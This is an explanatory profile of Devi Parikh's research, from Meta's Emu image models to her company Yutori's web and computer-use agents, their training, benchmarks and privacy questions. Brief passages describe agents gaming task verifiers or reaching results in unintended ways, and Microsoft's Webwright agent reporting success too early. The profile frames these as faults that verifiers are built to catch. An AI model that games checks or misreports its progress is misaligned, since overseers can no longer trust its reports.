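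The team started with billions of images. Automatic filters removed offensive content, pictures covered in text and images that did not match their captions. Further filters, including one based on the number of likes, left 200,000. Trained annotators cut these to 20,000, and specialists in photography chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as composition and lighting. The team gave each image a new caption and limited fine-tuning to 15,000 steps of 64 images, or about 480 passes through the set, because training for too long would have narrowed the range of what the model could draw.

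Raters compared Emu's images with those the same model made before fine-tuning. They preferred Emu's 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts and 91.2% of the time on a set based on what real users ask for. Against SDXL, a leading public model at the time, Emu won 68.4% and 71.3% of comparisons on the same two sets. The next table shows how Emu's win rate against SDXL varied with the number of fine-tuning images.

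| Fine-tuning images | Raters preferred Meta's model (%) | Tie (%) | Raters preferred SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 1.4 | 73.9 |
| 100 | 60.3 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 1.9 | 35.0 |
| 2,000 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 30.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 images. This supports the team's hypothesis that the model could already make attractive pictures and only needed steering towards them.

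The method builds in a particular taste. The specialists looked for vivid colours and strong contrast, and avoided images with one dominant colour. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such standards are subjective and depend on culture. In the Strokes study, people often preferred something other than the default, whereas fine-tuning pushes all of Emu's pictures towards one idea of what looks good. Most people liked the results, but the ratings don't show whether individual users got the picture they had in mind.

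Parikh is one of five equal last authors on a 26-author paper, a position that usually indicates supervision. She was a senior director by then, and the paper lists seven other people as core contributors. She and nine others also wrote a follow-up, *Emu Video* (Girdhar, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which describes a model that makes an image from text, then makes a video from the text and the image. Raters preferred the model's videos to those from Google's Imagen Video 81% of the time.

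These systems are no longer current. By July 2025, Runway, which sells AI video tools, was preparing an interactive game product and aiming to simulate the physical world, according to Fortune (2025). Controlling the output is still a problem. In Stanford University's *Stanford scholars train AI to better augment human creativity* (2026), researchers describe artists' frustration with text-to-image tools and their own work on open-source software for guiding the results.

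### Objections and replies

Ternasky-Holland and Bussey (2025), in *A New Perspective on Gen AI in Art Practice*, acknowledge that many people in the arts and film have criticised the growing use of generative AI, although some see it as an opportunity. One concern is lost work. Maya Ackerman, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in PodRocket's *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity, w/ Dr. Maya Ackerman* that many well-funded tools are designed to replace creators, while tools that assist them are underfunded.

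Parikh's sketching research clearly belongs with the tools that assist people. Make-A-Scene partly shares that purpose, since it gives the user more to do. Emu is harder to classify because it makes polished pictures from a short prompt, which can help people who cannot draw but can also take work from illustrators.

Training data raises other objections. Singer and colleagues wrote that their models had learned social biases from the web and probably exaggerated them. The researchers removed sexual images, captions with toxic words and pictures that probably had watermarks from their training data. The Make-A-Scene and Make-A-Video teams also used public datasets, which other researchers can check for bias. Emu's training images came from an internal Meta collection, so outsiders cannot check them. Using public data does not show that the people who made the pictures agreed to this use,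 and the three papers do not discuss their consent.

Meta at first gave only selected artists and some employees access to Make-A-Scene, describing this as a way to get feedback and not mentioning misuse. Dai and colleagues warned that Emu could produce biased, misleading or offensive images. They reported building special test sets and spending "multiple hours" on red-teaming, or deliberately trying to get harmful output from a model. They did not publish the results, so readers cannot tell how well these precautions worked.

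As a co-author, Parikh shares responsibility for these replies about bias and misuse. Neither the papers nor the published summaries of her interviews on creativity include an answer from her about lost work or artists' consent.

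## Yutori and agents that use the web

In 2024 Parikh turned from models that make pictures to web agents, AI systems that operate websites on a user's behalf. She and her co-founders named their company Yutori, after a Japanese word for breathing room. They hope people will have more of it once software handles their routine online errands.

### How the company began

Parikh, Batra and Das had met for dinner every week for years to exchange ideas, and they had long talked about starting a company to build AI agents. According to Goldman, Parikh and Das left Meta in 2024 to start it, and Batra joined them a couple of months later. Parikh and Das are co-chief executives.

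Yutori announced $15 million in seed funding in March 2025. Radical Ventures led the round, and the individual investors included the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Jeff Dean. In *Announcing Yutori's mission and Seed funding round*, Das, Parikh and Batra (2025) said they wanted to give everyone an "AI chief-of-staff" for everyday digital tasks. Rob Toews of Radical Ventures told Goldman that the quality of the team matters more at the seed stage than the idea, the product or the market. The investment is therefore better evidence of the founders' reputation than of demand for web agents.

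Parikh gave two main reasons for starting the company. Tong (2025) reported in *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup* that she thought chatbots were not doing people's tasks for them. She also told Goldman that existing products make it harder for large companies to design something from scratch, which she had often seen at Meta. She wanted an agent's display to change with the task. An agent ordering dinner might show the restaurants it had considered and a few dishes to confirm, while one following the news might produce a timeline.

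OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all built models that operate computers, so existing products did not keep large companies out of the field. Her argument may hold better for interface design, since many of their users were already accustomed to a chat window.

### Scouts and Delegate

Yutori's first product, Scouts, came out in June 2025. A user describes something to watch for, and agents keep checking websites and send an email when they find it. Das set one up to tell him when a tennis court in a San Francisco park became free at 7:30 on Monday mornings, though he still booked the court himself. Unlike Google Alerts, a Scout can open a browser and click through a site to reach information such as a booking calendar.

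One agent divides the work among specialised agents and filters what they find, according to AI Engineer's company profile, *Yutori*. The agents also search past reports so that they don't send the same news twice. In December 2025, when Scouts opened to everyone, an average run used 76 agents and cost 35 cents, according to Yutori's *What's New* (2026).

In April 2026, Yutori let Scouts act on what they found. Users could connect them to services such as Gmail and Slack, or log them in to other websites through a desktop app called Yutori Local. A Scout could then make a reservation, file an expense or keep a spreadsheet up to date.

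Yutori launched Delegate later that month. SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Parikh told it, in no particular order, everything she had to do that day. Delegate made a task list, put some items on her calendar, started research on others and flagged where it needed more access. It could not complete every task. Parikh said agents should work in the background and "draw our attention only when they need something from us".

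In 2025 the founders described a consumer product and had no plans to charge for it, but Yutori has since aimed Delegate at company founders, salespeople, recruiters and investors. Das said the company was prioritizing uses at work because that was where it saw demand, according to a summary of an interview with him in TBPN Digest's *Yutori launches web agent product letting users autonomously execute tasks* (2026).

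### Screenshots or page code

A web agent can take a screenshot of a page or read its document object model (DOM). The DOM is the browser's structured description of the page and contains text and labelled buttons. In TWIML AI's *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025), Parikh argued for screenshots, saying that the DOM is brittle and that agents using screenshots cope better with unfamiliar sites.

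Yutori explained why the same month in *The bitter lesson for web agents*. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods backed by more computing power tend to beat hand-built ones. Yutori gives the example of a basketball score on the NBA's website. The page first loads with an empty placeholder, and the browser fetches the score a fraction of a second later, so an agent that reads only the original code doesn't find it.

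Waiting for the page to finish loading solves that problem, but the code can still leave out something that a shopper sees on the screen. On a shop's page for a cube of the metal osmium, the code for the size menu listed the 25.4 mm cube without saying that it had sold out. The stock level was in a block of data that arrived with the page, and a script used it to show the shopper that the cube was sold out. ChatGPT got the answer wrong. Asking whether the cube is in stock is much like visual question answering, with a web page as the image.

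Page code is also long. Yutori sampled 250 pages that Scouts had visited and found an average of 158,457 text tokens per page. A Scout interacted with about 115 pages a day, so reading them in full would take about 18 million tokens. At 75 cents per million input tokens, the price Yutori later set in *Introducing Navigator n1* (2026), that would cost about $14 a day for one Scout.

A developer can filter the code to leave only the parts an agent needs, but the filters make mistakes. One widely used tool looks for elements that programmers have marked as buttons or links, so it missed a button for exporting a citation that one site's programmers had built from a general-purpose text element.

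These examples show that reading page code can fail, but not how often it fails compared with reading screenshots. Yutori did not report a test of the two methods in otherwise identical agents, or say how many tokens its screenshots used. *Beyond Pixels*, a 2025 paper on DOM downsampling, argues for using page code. It points out that services running large models resize images before processing them, which makes it hard to click on an exact spot. It proposes shrinking the DOM, since leading language models are good at interpreting page code.

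### Training the first Navigator

Yutori's first web model, n1, followed the screenshot argument closely. It took in a screenshot and returned an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The company built n1 from Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that can process images, and described the training in *Introducing Navigator* (2025).

The model first learned from a large collection of recorded browsing sessions, including failed ones, which gave it a broad knowledge of websites. It then trained only on clean, successful sessions. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried tasks on both simulated and live websites and training adjusted it towards behaviour that scored well.

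The model made 16 attempts at each task, and the training method compared each attempt's score with the others. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts succeed. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives successes an advantage of +1.73 and failures an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

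A browsing attempt could take more than five minutes, and waiting for the slowest would have left expensive chips idle. Yutori therefore kept updating the model while attempts were still running. This meant that some attempts came from slightly older versions of the model, so each action's contribution to the update needed a correction:

min(p_now / p_then, C) × A × ∇ log p_now

Here p_then is the probability the older version gave the action, p_now is the probability the current model gives it, A is the advantage, and ∇ log p_now is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If the probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the action counts 1.5 times as much. C limits the correction so that a few actions can't dominate the update. Yutori found that training this way was three times as fast.

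The reward also shrank by 0.5% for every step between an action and the end of the task, which encouraged shorter routes. A success 20 steps away counted as 0.90, and one 40 steps away as 0.82. After reinforcement learning, the model took 30% fewer steps on average.

Yutori scored attempts using page code, though it had advised against relying on that code for agents. For a task such as checking a restaurant's availability next Wednesday, a small program read the selected restaurant, date and time from the DOM. The program can rely on page code because it has to work on only one site, whereas the agent has to work on sites it has never seen.

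### Adding code and the desktop

Six months later, in May 2026, Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* described a model that could still click and type but could now also read a page's DOM and change it by writing JavaScript. Filling in a form several pages long took one minute instead of two, and collecting information from a crowded page took five steps instead of 22.

In one example, the model had to list the available sizes of a Nike shoe. It wrote a short program that treated struck-through or grey text as a sign that a size had sold out. That rule depends on the design of one website, so it is the kind of brittle shortcut Yutori had warned about. But here the model writes the rule when it needs it and can check the result against a screenshot.

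Batra (2026) defended this combination in *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*. He compared a browser to a game engine because in both, the code determines what appears on the screen, but the picture is hard to work out from the code. The model can therefore write code when that is quicker, then check the screen to see whether it worked.

Batra mainly argued against the idea that websites will soon offer agents an API, an interface through which programs can request data directly. He accepted that the most popular sites might, but he showed a restaurant whose menu existed only as blurry pictures in a gallery, and a school district that published its purchasing records as scanned documents. Organisations like these are unlikely to build an API for agents. He also conceded that clicking through Google Flights makes little sense when other services already supply the data, even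 though Yutori uses such tasks to test its models.

Yutori moved beyond the browser in August 2026 with n2, a computer-use model that can operate a whole desktop computer through the screen, the command line or code. Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) gives the example of renaming 100 holiday photographs from names like "IMG_1337.jpg" to names like "paris-trip-001.jpg". With a mouse and keyboard, the model would have to select and retype each name, but on the command line it can rename them all with a single loop. Some programs have no useful command-line controls, so the model also has to learn when to switch between these methods.

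Yutori used its own agents to produce the training tasks, in a repeating process:

1. Agents explore an application to find out what it can do, and Yutori uses what they find to create tasks.
2. Each task gets a verifier, a test of whether the agent completed it. The verifier inspects the final state of the computer and ignores the agent's own report. It may be a program that looks for a calendar invitation, or a language model that applies written criteria when success is harder to define.
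3. Agents attempt the tasks to expose faults in the verifiers. Suppose an agent creates an invitation for the wrong day. A verifier that checks only whether an invitation exists would pass it, so the company would need to add the date to the test. The company also looks for correct work that fails the test and for agents that get the right result in an unintended way.
4. After training, Yutori studies the new model's failures and uses them to design the next tasks.

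This produced more than 10,000 tasks in two months. Once the model could solve a task reliably, Yutori moved it out of reinforcement learning and used it as an example for the model to copy. The method used for n1 compared 16 attempts at a task, so the model learned nothing from a task if every attempt scored zero. For n2, the company experimented with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that usually has extra information. Self-distillation reached its best performance four times as fast and worked particularly well on these unsolved tasks.

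The verifiers matter because agents are often wrong about whether they have finished. Microsoft's Webwright, a web agent that works mainly by writing commands, often reported success too early, so its developers made it run a final script and judge the logs and screenshots before it could stop.

### How well the models perform

Yutori has published results on several benchmarks. These are the main ones for each model:

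| Model | Released | Benchmark | Score | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | November 2025 | Online-Mind2Web | 78.7% | Halluminate |
| n1.5 | May 2026 | Online-Mind2Web | 97.3% | The benchmark's creators at Ohio State University, with Careerflow |
| n2 | August 2026 | OSWorld 2.0 | 65.2% (partial score) | Yutori |

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The score for n1.5 is the most convincing of the three because the benchmark's creators checked it, and it was higher than Yutori's own estimate of 94.5%. Halluminate, which evaluated n1, had also worked with Yutori on a benchmark. n1 scored 78.7% with human evaluators but 64.7% with the benchmark's automatic marker. Because the two methods can differ this much, the 92.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 under automatic marking does not show how far behind n1.5 it was.

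Because n1.5 failed only eight tasks, Batra said it was time to retire the benchmark. He said that on two other benchmarks, its lead in accuracy over models from Anthropic and OpenAI was within statistical noise, although Yutori called it the most capable computer-use model for the web in its announcement. He put more weight on cost, which was about 80 cents a task compared with $2.30.

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. The paper *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes earlier benchmarks as mostly short and narrow, and its own tasks as complete pieces of work that often involve several applications. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. One task is to submit an expense claim. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and a model's partial score is the share it passes. If the checkpoints count equally, a model that passes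 18 of 27 gets a partial score of 67% without finishing the task.

At launch, n2 ranked behind two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, in Yutori's own comparison. By 3 September 2026, it was sixth in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Steel.dev, which keeps another leaderboard, lists other models that score higher than n2 and notes how the tests differed.

| Model | Partial score | Tested by | Difference in the test |
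|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Anthropic | Changed some tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | OpenAI | Only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Anthropic | Average of five runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | OpenAI | Only tasks that work offline |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Google | Only tasks that work offline; best of three runs |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | Meta | None noted |
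| Navigator n2 | 65.2% | Yutori | None noted |

The differences make the exact order uncertain, but n2 is clearly not the leader. Its advantage is price, which Yutori puts at $1.46 a task. Simular, another company that builds agents, reported a score of 73.0% at $15.70 a task. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5% when the benchmark's creators tested it, and the full run cost about $2,750, or $25 a task. n2's result is strong for a small company, and the model has only 27 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers.

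However, people who delegate work to a model may care more about the share of tasks it finishes. Muse Spark 1.3, whose partial score is close to n2's, fully completed 32.0% of the tasks. Yutori published only the partial score for n2.

### Mistakes, permission and privacy

Parikh presents reliability as central to the company's work. In *Why The Future Of AI Runs Quietly In The Background*, an interview in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, she spoke of building trustworthy agents that can handle real work, not just demonstrations. Even an agent that succeeded at 97.3% of benchmark tasks would get through ten such tasks without a mistake only about 76% of the time, if its failures were independent.

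Some mistakes are also hard to undo. In one of Yutori's tests, a model had to choose the fastest delivery for an order. Before reinforcement learning, it wrongly assumed the fastest option was already selected and clicked "Place your order". Afterwards, it checked first and changed the delivery time. This is encouraging, but it is one example that the company chose.

The same problem makes training expensive, because an agent cannot practise buying things on a real website without spending money. Das said that Yutori uses simulated sites instead and relies on the similarity between online shops. The company has some evidence that this practice carries over to real sites. After n1 trained on an imitation of Google Flights, it improved on the real site, which it had not used in reinforcement learning.

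Users can tell Delegate to make a plan and wait for permission, allow it a few kinds of action, or give it more freedom, and they can watch it work in a window. Parikh had also left the final choice to the person in her research on creative tools. With Delegate, control and convenience conflict more, because an agent that asks about every step saves users little work.

Yutori's announcements of its Navigator models report accuracy, speed and cost, but not how often the models do something harmful or unwanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes such a figure. On an internal test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% (lower is better). A similar test would be more useful than another accuracy score for deciding whether to trust Delegate with a bank account. Parikh does not appear to have taken a public position on wider AI risks or on regulation.

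Das said that Yutori Local is a desktop app so that passwords never leave the user's device. The contents of an account may still leave it, because an agent that answers email has to process the messages somewhere. Yutori also says that it never trains on Delegate users' data and that it holds SOC 2 Type II certification, which involves an outside audit of security controls. Scouts may also reveal a user's plans, such as finding a new job or flat. Users have been able to make Scouts private since December 2025, but anyone with the link can open a public one.
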